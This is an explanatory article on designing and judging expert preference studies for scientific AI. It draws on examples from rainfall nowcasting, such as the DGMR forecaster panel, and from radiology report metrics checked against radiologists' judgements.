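# Expert preference studies for evaluating scientific AI: how to design, analyse and judge them

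## What an expert preference study is

An expert preference study is an evaluation in which practitioners of a field compare outputs and say which they prefer. When the study evaluates AI, at least one output comes from an AI system and the others come from rival systems or human professionals. Weather forecasters, radiologists, mathematicians and research scientists have all taken part in such studies. The studies usually began because someone suspected that an automatic score left out something the profession cares about.

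A forecaster might compare three rain forecasts for the same storm, one from a new AI model, one from an older AI model and one from the software her office already uses. The forecasts are labelled only A, B and C, and a program has shuffled their order. She also sees a radar picture of the rain that fell. She ranks the three forecasts from best to worst, then does the same for the next storm. *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* (Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar trial with forecasters at the Met Office, Britain's national weather service.

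The storm is a *case*, one item on which researchers compare the systems. In other studies, a case might be a radiograph or a theorem. The forecaster is a *rater*. The older model and the office software are *comparators*, which the new model is compared with (a comparator can also be a piece of human work). Hiding the sources behind letters is *blinding*. The rain that fell is the *ground truth*, meaning what actually happened or, for a tumour or a theorem, what is true. The forecaster saw the radar picture of the rain before she ranked the panels, so she made a *judgement with hindsight*. If she had ranked them before seeing it, she would have made a *judgement without hindsight* and might have chosen differently. If fifty forecasters each rank the panels for twenty storms, the researchers have 1,000 judgements, and if the new model comes top in 620 of them, its *first-choice share* is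 62%.

That 62% depends on which models were compared. A model could rank first on every storm and still get all of them badly wrong, as long as the other two were worse.

### Better, as good, or indistinguishable

Researchers can use raters to test whether the AI output is better than the comparator, whether it is as good as a human professional's work, or whether experts can tell the two apart. People often confuse these questions, but the answers can differ for the same set of outputs. Suppose an AI system and a radiologist each write a report on each of 100 chest X-rays. A second radiologist, the rater, sees each X-ray with both reports, unlabelled. She says which report is better or that she has no preference, and then guesses which one the AI wrote.

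| Rater's verdict | Cases | Cases where the rater also picked out the AI report |
|---|---|---|
| AI report better | 30 | 27 |
| No preference | 35 | 31 |
| Radiologist's report better | 35 | 34 |
| All | 100 | 92 |

The AI did not do better than the radiologist, winning 30 of the 100 cases and losing 35. By one common measure it was as good, since raters found its report at least as good in 65 cases. Experts could tell the two apart in 92 cases, where guessing would get about 50. A press officer could truthfully describe the same study as "AI matches or beats radiologists in two cases out of three" or "Experts spot the machine nine times in ten".

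The claim of being "as good as" needs the most care. Counted the same way, the radiologist's report was at least as good in 70 cases, so the claim depends heavily on ties. Anyone claiming parity should say beforehand how large a shortfall would still count as parity, then show that the data rule out a larger one. Finding no difference is not enough, because a study with six cases would miss almost any real difference.

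Published results differ in how they count ties. In GDPval, an OpenAI evaluation, professionals from 44 occupations compare unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI models and some by people in the same trade. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the evaluation, reported wins plus ties for the best model it tested, Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced. Graders judged 47.6% of the model's deliverables to be better than or as good as the human's, so the human's work won outright a little more than half the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes its GDPval figures from a public leaderboard that gives both wins alone and wins plus ties. Its chart shows wins alone unless the reader selects the other measure from a menu.

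Whether experts can tell the outputs apart is a separate question from how good the outputs are. Raters may recognise a machine's report by its layout and like it better for that, and a report that easily passes for human work may describe the wrong lung. Asking experts for their opinion is also unlikely to settle whether they can tell the difference. In *Simultaneous synthesis of perfusion and ventilation images from CT* (2026), four nuclear medicine physicians rated AI-made lung images on a scale whose top mark meant "indistinguishable from clinically acquired images". A top mark records a physician's impression that the image would pass for a real one. To test whether it does, researchers would have to mix real and synthetic images and count the physicians' correct guesses.

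### How it differs from exams, metrics, open votes and trials

Many AI benchmarks work like school exams. Someone writes questions with known answers, and a person or program checks each output against the answer key. This checking is quick and repeatable, and when the key is trustworthy there is little reason to ask anyone which output they prefer. A key also gives each system an absolute score, such as 40 out of 100, that doesn't depend on how other systems performed.

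An automatic metric is a score computed by formula or program, without a human judgement of the output. *Forecast verification*, a reference website written by meteorologists, gives an invented year of daily rain forecasts as an example. Rain came as forecast on 82 days (hits), came without a forecast on 23 (misses) and failed to come when forecast on 38 (false alarms). The *critical success index*, a standard score, is the number of hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, which here is 82 / (82 + 23 + 38), or about 0.57. The same website lists the "eyeball" method, looking at forecast and observation side by side, among the oldest and best ways to verify a forecast, but warns that it is prone to individual bias. An expert preference study is roughly the eyeball method with controls added. Many experts judge the outputs, with labels hidden and the order shuffled, and their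 preferences are counted. These controls reduce the effect of any one person's bias, but not of a bias that the whole profession shares.

Open voting sites also collect preferences. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a visitor types in any request, reads two unlabelled answers from different AI models and votes for one. The site gathers far more votes than any panel of specialists could give, on requests that real people chose to make. But the organisers of such sites do not choose who votes or on what, and a visitor who asks about a drug interaction may not be able to tell which answer is right. In an expert preference study, the researchers choose both the raters and the cases, so the result holds for that profession and that kind of case, but the sample is much smaller.

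A trial that measures outcomes goes further than any of these. Researchers might randomly assign hospitals to read scans with or without an AI system, then count missed cancers. Preferences can mislead here, since the image a radiologist likes best need not be the one on which she finds the most disease. *Cardiac-Specific AI Reconstruction Versus Hybrid Iterative Reconstruction for Emergency Coronary CT Angiography* (2026) describes its result as comparative visual preference, not as a measure of whether each segment of artery was clear enough for diagnosis. Two radiologists compared pairs of heart scans, one version processed by AI and one by an older method, and scored each pair as AI superior, no preference or older method superior. They could see which was which, so the study was not blinded.

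### Origins in psychology, radiology and weather forecasting

Measuring something by asking people which of two items is better goes back to Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he considered qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. The same person, shown the same pair twice, will sometimes reverse the verdict, and Thurstone used how often this happens to estimate how far apart the two items are. If a judge prefers drawing A to drawing B in 55% of comparisons, the two are close in perceived excellence, whereas a 95% preference puts them far apart. From the percentages for every pair, he could place all the drawings on a single scale. In *The Measurement of Value*, he later called the unit of this scale "frankly subjective" but noted that the method still allows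 formal checks of consistency. For example, the distances from A to B and from B to C together predict how often people should prefer A to C, and this prediction can be compared with their actual choices.

Thurstone did not allow "equal" as an answer. Many AI studies do, and researchers must then decide how to count ties. He also thought it safe to pool a group's answers only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices". If half of a panel of radiologists loves very sharp images and the other half distrusts them, the vote comes out at 50%, and a reader would conclude that sharp and soft images look equally good, although no one on the panel thinks so. In a companion paper, *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*, Thurstone showed how to calculate pairwise shares from full rankings, which take much less work to collect. A forecaster who ranks A over B over C, for example,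 has given three pairwise verdicts.

Radiologists began studying their own film reading after an attempt to compare equipment failed. In 1947 Birkelo and colleagues tried to find out which of four chest-imaging systems was best for tuberculosis screening, but could not, because the people reading the films differed from one another more than the systems did. Two years later Garland found that radiologists erred on 33% of films that contained an abnormality. He judged errors against the consensus of a group of experts, so the ground truth was also a human judgement. *Errors and fallibility in radiology*, a history of X-ray reading from 1947 to 1960, connects the "fallible trained observer" of those years with today's claims that AI beats radiologists. According to *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* (2026), the profession now treats variation between readers as evidence about how they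 see and think, as well as a limitation.

Most of that research asks whether readers find the disease. Alongside it radiologists developed studies that ask only which image they would rather have. For *Best-Quality Vessel Identification Using Vessel Quality Measure in Multiple-Phase Coronary CT Angiography* (2016), two radiologists with ten and seven years' experience compared pairs of images of the same heart vessel, placed left and right at random, without knowing which of the pair a computer had scored higher. The researchers then checked the computer's ranking against the radiologists' choices. In *Standardized assessment of vascular reconstruction kernels in photon-counting CT angiographies*, six radiologists had to choose between images of leg arteries that software had processed with seven different settings. Seven settings make 21 possible pairs, and with 16 positions in the leg that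 came to 336 comparisons. The researchers chose pairs over ratings because most of the differences were slight, and because choosing took the readers less time and effort. That seems right to me as a general matter of design, though it is the kind of thing a

 researcher should try out on a few cases first, since a forced choice does not record how slight the difference was.

The vocabulary for what "better" might mean comes from weather forecasting. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) separated three kinds of goodness. *Consistency* is the match between a forecast and what the forecaster believes. *Quality* is the match between the forecast and what then happens. *Value* is the benefit, economic or otherwise, that people gain by using the forecast to make decisions. A forecast can easily be high in quality but low in value, or the reverse. *Forecast verification* gives the example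 of a model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in a region where storms do break out, but not in the spots the model picked. The forecast would do poorly on most standard scores, yet a forecaster writing a public warning might find it very useful. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, by contrast, is nearly always right but of little use to anyone.

### Why value needs a user

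One can compute a forecast's quality from the forecast and the weather, but its value also depends on what somebody would do with it. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and explain the simple decision model that meteorologists use to calculate that value. In the model, a user will lose L if bad weather strikes, unless she spends C in advance to prevent the loss. She should spend C when the probability of bad weather is higher than C/L.

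Suppose gritting the roads costs one council a tenth of what an icy night would cost it, and another six tenths. The first should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 10%, the second only when it is above 60%. A better model raises tonight's forecast from 20% to 40%, and ice forms. The forecast has improved, but neither council benefits, because the first would have gritted anyway and the second still wouldn't grit. Palmer and Richardson found that a forecast's value depended on the user's costs in the same way for real rainfall forecasts in Europe in the summer of 2014. For users with a very high or very low ratio of cost to loss, the European weather centre's single high-resolution forecast was worth no more than knowing how often such rain usually falls. The centre's ensemble, a set of many forecasts that gives users a probability, was valuable to a much wider range of users.

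The model's own weakness is that it assumes users understand probabilities and always act on them correctly. *What is the true value of forecasts?* objects that such calculations show nothing about the value actual users get. The alternative is to ask someone who does the work. A forecaster who has issued flood warnings can say which of three forecasts she would rather have had, and her answer reflects habits and constraints that no one has written into a formula. Her answer is still an estimate of usefulness, because she has not made the decision with that forecast or experienced the result.

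### Why the method spread with open-ended AI

An answer key is enough to grade an AI system that only has to name the animal in a photograph. Images, reports and proofs are harder to grade because a task can have many good answers that look nothing like one another. Two radiology reports may share hardly a phrase and both be right, while a third copies one of them almost word for word but drops a "no" and reverses the diagnosis. A proof can be correct and still be so obscure that mathematicians learn little from it. Patwardhan and colleagues made expert comparison their main measure because their tasks, which took a professional seven hours on average, were too complex to grade automatically, and because graders often weigh structure, style and relevance as well as correctness. They also valued win rates for having no natural ceiling, since researchers can replace the human comparator with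 a stronger model once models regularly beat it. The drawback is the amount of grader time needed. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and testing a single model required nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or nearly 2,000 in total.

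## What experts notice that metrics miss, and what they overlook

When each comparison takes an hour of professional time, a study is only worth running if a metric might give the wrong answer. Researchers in rainfall forecasting and radiology have scored the same outputs by formula and by expert judgement, so both are good fields in which to look for such errors. The experts caught faults that the usual scores had rewarded. But because they judged one case at a time, they could not see other faults that anyone can find by counting over many cases.

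### The DGMR study

*Nowcasting* means forecasting rain for the next hour or two. The established method moves the rain in the latest radar picture along with the estimated wind. PySTEPS, a widely used open-source program, does this and adds random variation to produce many possible forecasts. By 2021, neural networks trained on past radar pictures scored better than such programs on standard measures, but their forecasts grew blurrier further into the future.

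Ravuri and colleagues, a team mostly from DeepMind and the Met Office, built a network called DGMR (deep generative model of rainfall) to avoid the blur. It uses 20 minutes of radar to forecast the next 90. During training, two other networks were trained to distinguish its forecasts from real radar, one using single frames and the other using whole sequences. Blurred forecasts were easy for them to detect. A further penalty kept the average of several forecasts close to the rain that actually fell, so that forecasting plausible rain in the wrong place was not enough.

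To find out whether forecasters would value the difference, the team recruited 56 of them from the Met Office's 24-hour operations centre. Their jobs all involve interpreting forecasts and issuing guidance or warnings. After three practice trials, each forecaster ranked forecasts in 20 trials that no other forecaster received, ten with medium rain (above 5 mm an hour) and ten with heavy rain (above 10 mm an hour). At the end, all 56 ranked forecasts of the same three storms.

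In each trial, forecasters saw the radar picture at the start, three anonymous forecasts in shuffled order, and the rain observed 30, 60 and 90 minutes later, so they judged with hindsight. The forecasts came from DGMR, PySTEPS and an "axial attention" network adapted from an earlier rain model called MetNet. Forecasters were asked to base their preference on their opinion of "accuracy and value".

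Because each forecaster was given different trials, the study could cover 1,120 trials, and no single odd storm or forecaster could decide the result. These trials cannot show whether two forecasters would agree about the same storm, but the three shared storms help to check this.

DGMR came first in 89% of the medium-rain judgements (95% confidence interval 86% to 92%) and 90% of the heavy-rain ones (87% to 92%), but the published intervals are calculated as if each forecaster's ten answers came from ten different people. The Met Office's chief meteorologist, who was on neither the research team nor the panel, picked the three shared storms because they would be hard to forecast. DGMR's first-choice share was 93% for intense showers over eastern Scotland, but 73% for both a decaying band of heavy rain and a low-pressure system, clearly below its share in the main trials. Forecasters found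 it hard to choose between DGMR and PySTEPS for the low-pressure system.

### How a blurred forecast earns a good score

The critical success index (CSI) of a rain map is hits / (hits + misses + false alarms), with each square counted separately. A square is "rainy" if its rain exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose a map has 4 by 4 squares, each a kilometre wide, and a cloudburst drops 12 mm an hour on the middle four while the other twelve stay dry. A sharp forecast predicts the same cloudburst one square too far south and one too far east, so only one square overlaps. A blurred forecast spreads the same total rain evenly, at 3 mm an hour over all sixteen squares.

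| Forecast and threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, rain above 2 mm/h | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.14 |
| Blurred, rain above 2 mm/h | 4 | 0 | 12 | 0.25 |
| Sharp, rain above 10 mm/h | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.14 |
| Blurred, rain above 10 mm/h | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

At the low threshold, the blurred forecast scores better. The sharp forecast is penalised twice for its small displacement, once for the squares it missed and again for the squares where it predicted rain that didn't fall. A forecaster deciding whether to warn of flash flooding would still much rather have the sharp one, because it predicts the cloudburst and misplaces it by little more than a kilometre, while the blurred forecast contains no cloudburst. Networks tend to produce blurred forecasts because training usually rewards a low average error per square, and when the storm's path is uncertain, predicting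 a little rain everywhere can keep that error low.

Something similar happened in the DGMR study. All three neural networks that Ravuri and colleagues scored, including the axial attention model, beat PySTEPS on the critical success index. Yet 90 minutes ahead, the axial attention forecasts had no more detail than a map with 16 km squares, compared with 1 km squares in the radar data. Forecasters described them as "too bland". For the Scottish showers, 93% of the panel chose DGMR, a preference that would have been hard to predict from the two scores printed beside the forecasts.

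The table also shows that metrics can catch the blur if the threshold is raised to 10 mm. The power spectrum, which measures how much an image varies at each scale, from wide rain bands down to single showers, catches it too. The 16 km figure comes from that calculation and needed no forecaster. The spectrum could not have replaced the critical success index, because PySTEPS also does well on it even though its realistically textured rain is often in the wrong place. But the two metrics together already favoured DGMR, the only one of the three systems that did well on both. DGMR's 90% first-choice share among the panel is evidence that working forecasters care a great deal about that combination. A weather service that had looked only at the critical success index at a low threshold would have had little reason to suspect that anything was wrong with the blurred network.

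### Whether the forecasters were judging looks

DGMR was trained to produce output that other networks could not distinguish from real radar, so people who make the same comparison might naturally prefer its forecasts for their realism, whether or not the rain was in the right place. Ravuri and colleagues reject this, writing that meteorologists "were not swayed by the visual realism of the predictions".

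Ten of the 56 forecasters explained their rankings in interviews that followed a fixed script. They talked about location, extent, motion and intensity, and about trading one against another. Forecasters who had ranked a rival model first gave specific reasons, such as DGMR's heavy rain fading by the 90-minute mark or its trouble with isolated showers. This is some evidence that they weren't judging on sharpness alone.

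This is fairly weak evidence for a claim about all 56 forecasters. People who explain a choice afterwards may well give the reasons their profession respects, whether or not those were their real reasons. Some of the recorded comments are also about appearance. Forecasters called the axial attention forecasts "blocky" and "unrealistic", and praised DGMR for showing much more detail than they were used to. They could also see the observed rain, which let them check whether the forecast rain was in the right place but made it easy to pick whichever panel looked most like the radar picture.

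A better test would separate looks from accuracy. The researchers could take a DGMR forecast, move all its rain 30 km to one side, and show it in place of the original in a few trials. The altered forecast would look just as realistic but be badly wrong, so a forecaster who judges accuracy should rank it below a blurred forecast with the rain in the right place. By varying the shift, the researchers could also measure how many kilometres of error forecasters will accept in exchange for detail. They could instead blur DGMR's forecasts to 16 km and see whether they still win, which is easier to run but harder to interpret because blurring also removes real information about intensity. Four altered trials per forecaster would have given 224 direct observations of what forecasters were asked about in the interviews.

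### What a ranking of single forecasts cannot show

DGMR, like PySTEPS, can produce an ensemble, which is a set of different forecasts for the same storm. If 14 of 20 forecasts predict that a town will flood, the forecaster can put the chance of flooding at about 70%. The ensemble is *calibrated* if towns given a 70% chance flood about 70% of the time. If its forecasts are too similar, the ensemble is overconfident, and people who rely on it will be surprised too often.

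Experts who rank single forecast pictures cannot tell whether a system is overconfident. Suppose one system puts a storm over a town in all 20 of its forecasts, while another puts it there in ten and 20 km further north in the other ten. The storm hits the town. A rater who sees one forecast from each system may see two nearly identical pictures, or may prefer the first system because the picture from the second happened to show the storm further north. Over a season of such nights, however, the storm goes north half the time, and on those nights all 20 of the first system's forecasts are wrong. Showing raters the whole ensemble would not help much, because checking a 70% forecast requires counting outcomes over many nights.

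Ravuri and colleagues measured calibration separately from the expert study and found that DGMR was better calibrated with an extra processing step that makes its forecasts differ more from one another. The forecasters ranked forecasts made without that step, so DGMR's 89% and 90% are for the less well calibrated version.

Forecasters also ranked outputs in evaluations of two later nowcasting systems, NowcastNet and Nowcast3D. *Spread/Error relationship and spatial error structure of precipitation ensemble nowcasting* (Bonte, De Cruz and colleagues, 2026) calls evaluations of this kind, along with scores averaged over whole datasets, "necessary first steps" and then examines the ensembles themselves. The team produced 50 forecasts each with LDCast, a generative AI model, and STEPS, the method that PySTEPS implements, for ten thundery and ten steadier rain events over Belgium. At scales above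 about 5 km, the forecasts differed from one another by close to the size of the actual error. Their spread was therefore a reasonable guide to how wrong the forecast might be, although both ensembles were slightly overconfident overall.

The spread was a poor guide to *where* the forecast might be wrong. To test this, the researchers built scrambled ensembles, which kept the rain intensities and the texture of the differences between forecasts but put those differences in random places. On both spatial scores they computed, the scrambled ensembles did about as well as the real ones. A forecaster who saw the ensemble disagree over one valley and agree over the next would therefore learn little about which valley to watch. (Scrambled forecasts of this sort would also make good decoys for testing whether raters fall for texture.)

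This does not show that DGMR has the same problem, because Bonte and colleagues did not test it. They also had not retrained LDCast on Belgian radar. The two anonymous referees, whose reviews of the preprint the journal published in June 2026, were not very surprised by the result. One found it "not entirely unexpected given the information available to the models" and asked whether STEPS places its variations at random by design. The other thought it unlikely that alternatives such as DGMR would do better and asked the researchers to discuss the point. If that referee is right, a large panel of forecasters could keep preferring DGMR's pictures for years without noticing the problem.

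### Checking report metrics against radiologists

In radiology, by contrast, few developers can afford to have radiologists read every report that an AI system drafts, so they rely on metrics that compare the draft with a *reference*, the report a radiologist wrote for the same scan. Older metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE-L, measure how much wording the two reports share. Newer ones, including GREEN, CRIMSON and RadMatch, use an AI judge (a model that scores outputs in place of a human rater) to check for findings that are missing, invented or wrong in the draft.

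Researchers check a metric by having radiologists count the errors in a set of reports, then testing whether the metric ranks the reports in the same order as the error counts do. The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's tau. Each possible pair of reports scores +1 if the metric and the radiologists agree on which report is better and −1 if they disagree, and tau is the average of these scores. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.8 means they agree on 90% of pairs, and a tau of 0 means they agree on half, as would be expected by chance.

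The most widely used test set is ReXVal, in which six radiologists counted the errors in 200 candidate reports for 50 chest X-rays. The candidates are real reports written about other patients, chosen because they scored well on one of four metrics, so none is AI output. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) introduced another test set, RadPref, along with a metric. RadPref has 100 reference reports with two candidates each. Three chest radiologists rated every candidate from 1 ("completely wrong or clinically dangerous") to 5 and marked its errors. The preference between two candidates is the difference in their ratings.

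*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent comparison and adds two datasets. RadEvalExpert contains 624 chest X-ray reports written by three AI models. MetricEval-BodyCT, which the team built, contains 300 reports on CT scans of the chest or abdomen. An AI model had inserted errors into most of these 300 reports. The table gives Kendall's tau with the radiologists' error counts, using all errors for ReXVal and only clinically significant ones for the rest.

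| | ReXVal | RadEvalExpert | RadPref | MetricEval-BodyCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between radiologists | 0.81 | not given | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

On ReXVal, RadMatch agrees with radiologists almost as well as they agree with one another. On RadEvalExpert, which uses reports written by AI models, every metric does much worse, and the older ones carry practically no information. A developer who chose a metric for its ReXVal score would be relying on a test with no AI-written reports, which are the kind the metric is meant to judge.

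In the last column, RadMatch matches the radiologists' agreement with one another, but that agreement is only 0.40. They reached 0.69 when counting all errors, so they mostly agreed on what was wrong with a report and much less on which mistakes mattered. Because the radiologists set the standard, their disagreement about significance means this result cannot show that RadMatch judges it well.

It also matters who runs the comparison. RadMatch leads in a table compiled by its own developers, although they also report some unflattering results. When they used RadPref's ratings instead of its error counts, RadMatch and CRIMSON tied at 0.64. On most of the tests, just asking the same AI judge how many significant errors a report contained worked about as well as the full RadMatch method. RadMatch does, however, give a list of errors that a radiologist can check.

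The main thing radiologists notice and older metrics miss is how much an error matters for the patient. Leaving out a collapsed lung can kill a patient, whereas leaving out some calcium in the aorta of a 75-year-old changes nothing. In a 25-year-old, the same calcium would be worth following up. Baharoon and colleagues built these distinctions into their metric, CRIMSON, which gives an urgent finding a weight of 1, a less urgent one that still calls for action 0.5, a minor one 0.25 and an expected one 0. They also built 30 test cases around clinical judgements on which three radiologists agreed. CRIMSON ordered the reports correctly in all 30, GREEN in 10 and BLEU in 4. Because the same team designed both the metric and the test around the same principles, CRIMSON's perfect score is less informative than the other metrics' low scores.

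### Report length and the choice of reference

Two findings from 2026 make the agreement figures harder to trust. In *RadRef*, Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) found that report length alone correlates with the radiologists' error count on ReXVal at a tau of 0.546. Corbière and colleagues got a similar 0.59 from a plain word count, which is higher than their figure for ROUGE-L and not far below the one for GREEN.

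The likely reason is that a very sick patient with tubes, fluid and an enlarged heart gets a long report with many things to get wrong, while a healthy patient gets a short one with few. If researchers pool all the patients, a metric can look good by telling complicated cases from simple ones. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only reports about the same X-ray. When Schwartz and colleagues did this, BLEU's agreement with radiologists fell from 70.7% of pairs to 45.1%, which is below chance. CRIMSON had the highest agreement at 76.9%, followed by GREEN at 73.9%. That comparison did not include RadMatch, but RadMatch's developers found that its lead over CRIMSON on RadEvalExpert shrank from 0.27 to 0.10 when they compared only reports on the same study.

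The reference report is the other weak point. Radiologists who see the same things write them up differently. One may list every normal organ, while another writes only "no acute abnormality". In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a method they call REREF, in which an AI model rewrote reference reports in 12 ways, such as with fewer normal findings or more headings. Radiologists checked 480 of the rewritten reports and found a difference that could affect treatment in only six.

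Rewording the reference still changed the scores. In one example, an AI draft had missed a small, stable lung nodule but correctly said that the lining of the lungs looked normal. GREEN gave it 0.833 against the original reference and 0 against a version that summarised the normal findings more briefly. Rankings of whole systems changed too. On a large set of chest X-rays, the model Libra beat another, CheXOne, under RadCliQ-v1, the default metric of a public leaderboard. When the references were rewritten in 12 styles, CheXOne was significantly better under six, Libra under two, and they tied under the other four. CRIMSON was the most stable metric overall, partly because it ignores normal findings. Jeong and colleagues recommend scoring against several equivalent references and reporting how much the result varies, which seems an easy precaution to take before declaring one system better.

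A radiologist with the X-ray in front of her can see when a draft report and its reference both leave out the same tumour, but a metric that only compares the two texts cannot detect this. This is probably the radiologist's clearest advantage. To reproduce it, RadRef uses an AI model to estimate from the X-ray how likely each of 69 findings is, then scores the report against those estimates. It agreed with radiologists on 73.1% of ReXVal pairs, about as often as GREEN, without using a reference report.

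Radiologists can be unreliable judges even when they look at the image. Schwartz and colleagues had two radiologists check 200 reports against the X-rays and mark the errors, and the reliability of a single reader's error count was only 0.21, where 1 is perfect.

Some faults in AI-written reports become visible only across many cases. Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch on the output of 13 AI systems that write CT reports, using up to 5,125 scans per dataset. One system, CT-CHAT, reported partial lung collapse in 57% of the patients whose reference report mentioned it and in 49% of those whose reference report did not. Partial collapse is a common finding, so a radiologist reading one of these drafts would see either a correct statement or an ordinary mistake, and would have no reason to suspect that the system reports it almost regardless of the scan.

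### Deciding whether to run a study

A metric is enough when someone has checked it against the relevant profession's judgements, in like-for-like comparisons on the same kind of output, and when the gap between the systems' scores is larger than the shifts caused by harmless changes. A hospital that wants to know whether this month's version of its chest X-ray model is worse than last month's can reasonably use CRIMSON with several rewordings of each reference. It should not rely on BLEU for this, or on any metric supported only by a pooled correlation on ReXVal.

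Experts are needed when a new kind of system is evaluated, because it may have faults that the metric's designers never had to consider. The critical success index worked well enough while every forecasting program moved realistic-looking rain around a map, but it became misleading once neural networks began to produce blurred rain. A practical warning sign is that reasonable metrics rank the systems differently, as the critical success index and the power spectrum did for PySTEPS and the axial attention network. Experts are also needed when the claim is about the profession itself, such as that forecasters would rather work with the new model, because no metric can establish this.

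Expert preferences and statistical checks are both needed when people will act on the system's probabilities, or when it will handle so many cases that a small systematic fault adds up. A weather service choosing an ensemble for flood warnings should ask forecasters which forecasts they find useful, and separately count how often events given a 70% chance happen. A good result on one check does not make up for a bad result on the other.

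If it is still unclear which of these situations applies, a small pilot will usually settle it. The researcher picks the 20 or 30 cases on which the metrics disagree most and asks two or three practitioners to rank the outputs and explain their reasons. They may name a fault that a score can measure, as the power spectrum measures blur. Computing that score on every case takes less work than recruiting a panel, though a panel may still be needed to learn how much the fault matters to the people who would use the system. The 56 forecasters in the DGMR study ranked 1,456 sets of forecasts, including practice. Before asking for that much work, the researcher should be able to name a result that would change which system gets used.

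## Choosing the cases, the competing systems and what the expert may see

The same panel of forecasters may favour a different system if the researcher picks other storms, adds a stronger system to the comparison or shows the panel where the rain fell. A researcher who makes these choices after seeing the outputs can bias the result, even unintentionally, so it is best to fix them in writing first.

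### Which cases to include

A random sample is the easiest to interpret. Suppose a weather service picks 300 rainy days at random from its archive, and its forecasters rank a new model first on 60% of them. The service can expect a similar share next year, as long as the weather and the rival models stay much the same. But if severe storms make up only 2% of rainy days, the sample will contain about six, and the forecasters will spend most of their time on light rain.

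With automatic metrics, researchers can make up for uneventful cases by using more data. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Skilful nowcasting of extreme precipitation with NowcastNet*, introduced a rain model developed mainly at Tsinghua University and the China Meteorological Administration. They scored it on 288,000 US radar sequences picked evenly across places and times, far more than an expert panel could rank. This was three times as many as in their sample of wetter weather, because evenly picked sequences usually contain little rain.

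Stratified sampling suits expert studies better. The researcher divides the cases into groups, draws a fixed number from each and reports a share for each group. In the invented study below, forecasters compare a new model with one competing system.

| Kind of day | Share of all rainy days | Days in the study | New model first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain | 80% | 100 | 45 |
| Heavy rain | 18% | 100 | 60 |
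| Severe storm | 2% | 100 | 90 |
| All | 100% | 300 | 195 |

The new model came first on 195 of 300 days, or 65%. But severe storms make up a third of the days in the study and only 2% of rainy days in practice. To estimate how often the new model would come first in everyday use, the researcher multiplies its share of wins in each group by that group's share of rainy days and adds the results: 0.80 × 45% + 0.18 × 60% + 0.02 × 90% = 48.6%. Across the usual mix of rainy days, forecasters might therefore like the rival just as much.

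Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. The everyday figure depends mostly on the 100 days of light rain, so its margin of error is about ±8 percentage points, compared with ±5 for the raw 65%. A random sample of 150 days would have estimated the everyday figure just as precisely, but would have included only about three severe storms.

Everyday frequency isn't always the right weight, either. A service that mainly issues flood warnings might care about severe storms as much as about all other rain combined. With weights of 20%, 30% and 50%, the new model's share rises to 72%. If the researchers publish the share for each group, readers can apply their own weights.

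Zhang and colleagues showed their panel of forecasters only extreme rain. They first sampled radar sequences with a probability that rose with the amount of rain, then ranked them by how much rain exceeded 20 mm an hour and kept the top 1,200 for each country, the US and China. After the first step, they could still have reweighted the sample to represent everyday rain, by counting a sequence half as much if it had been twice as likely to be sampled. The second step made this impossible because it removed all the milder cases, leaving none to reweight. The panel's verdict therefore applies to extreme rain, as the paper's title suggests. The US cases fell on 93 days and the Chinese ones on 50, so many were probably parts of the same weather system, and the verdict covers fewer separate storms than the 1,200 cases per country imply.

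The DGMR study has a similar limit. Its preprint, *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar* (2021), reports that the forecasters' cases came from 2,126 high-intensity events in 2019, so DGMR's high share of first choices doesn't show whether forecasters would prefer it for drizzle.

Cases chosen by hand for their difficulty, like the three shared storms in the DGMR study, help show where a system fails. Researchers should report them separately, since nobody knows how often such storms occur. They should also have someone outside the development team choose the cases, as Ravuri and colleagues did, because developers usually know which storms make their model look good.

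Showing the panel only cases on which the systems clearly differ exaggerates the difference between them, although it saves time and is fine for a pilot that looks for faults. Suppose two models give nearly identical forecasts on 70 days out of 100, and the experts prefer the new one on 24 of the other 30. The new model is then preferred in 80% of the cases shown, but a weather service that switched to it would notice an improvement on about one day in four.

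### Which systems to compare

The right system to compare against depends on the decision the study will inform. A service considering replacing its software needs that software in the study, even if better systems exist. Researchers who claim to have the best model need the strongest published competitor, and those who want to know whether a new component helps should include the same model without it. Adding more systems makes the comparison more complete, but each one makes the ranking harder for the expert and lowers the share of first places that a system would get by chance.

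Three studies of rainfall models show how much a model's result depends on the competing systems. DGMR won its own study in 2021 but lost to NowcastNet in the NowcastNet study two years later. *Nowcast3D for effective precipitation nowcasting* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) then compared NowcastNet with a new model that uses radar readings from 24 heights instead of a flat map.

| | DGMR | NowcastNet | Nowcast3D |
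|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 56, UK | 62, China | 160, China |
| Rivals | PySTEPS, axial attention | PySTEPS, PredRNN, DGMR | PySTEPS, SimVP, NowcastNet |
| Storms | UK | US and China | China |
| Forecasts up to | 90 minutes | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Share expected by luck | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| Headline first-choice share | 89% | 71% | 57% |

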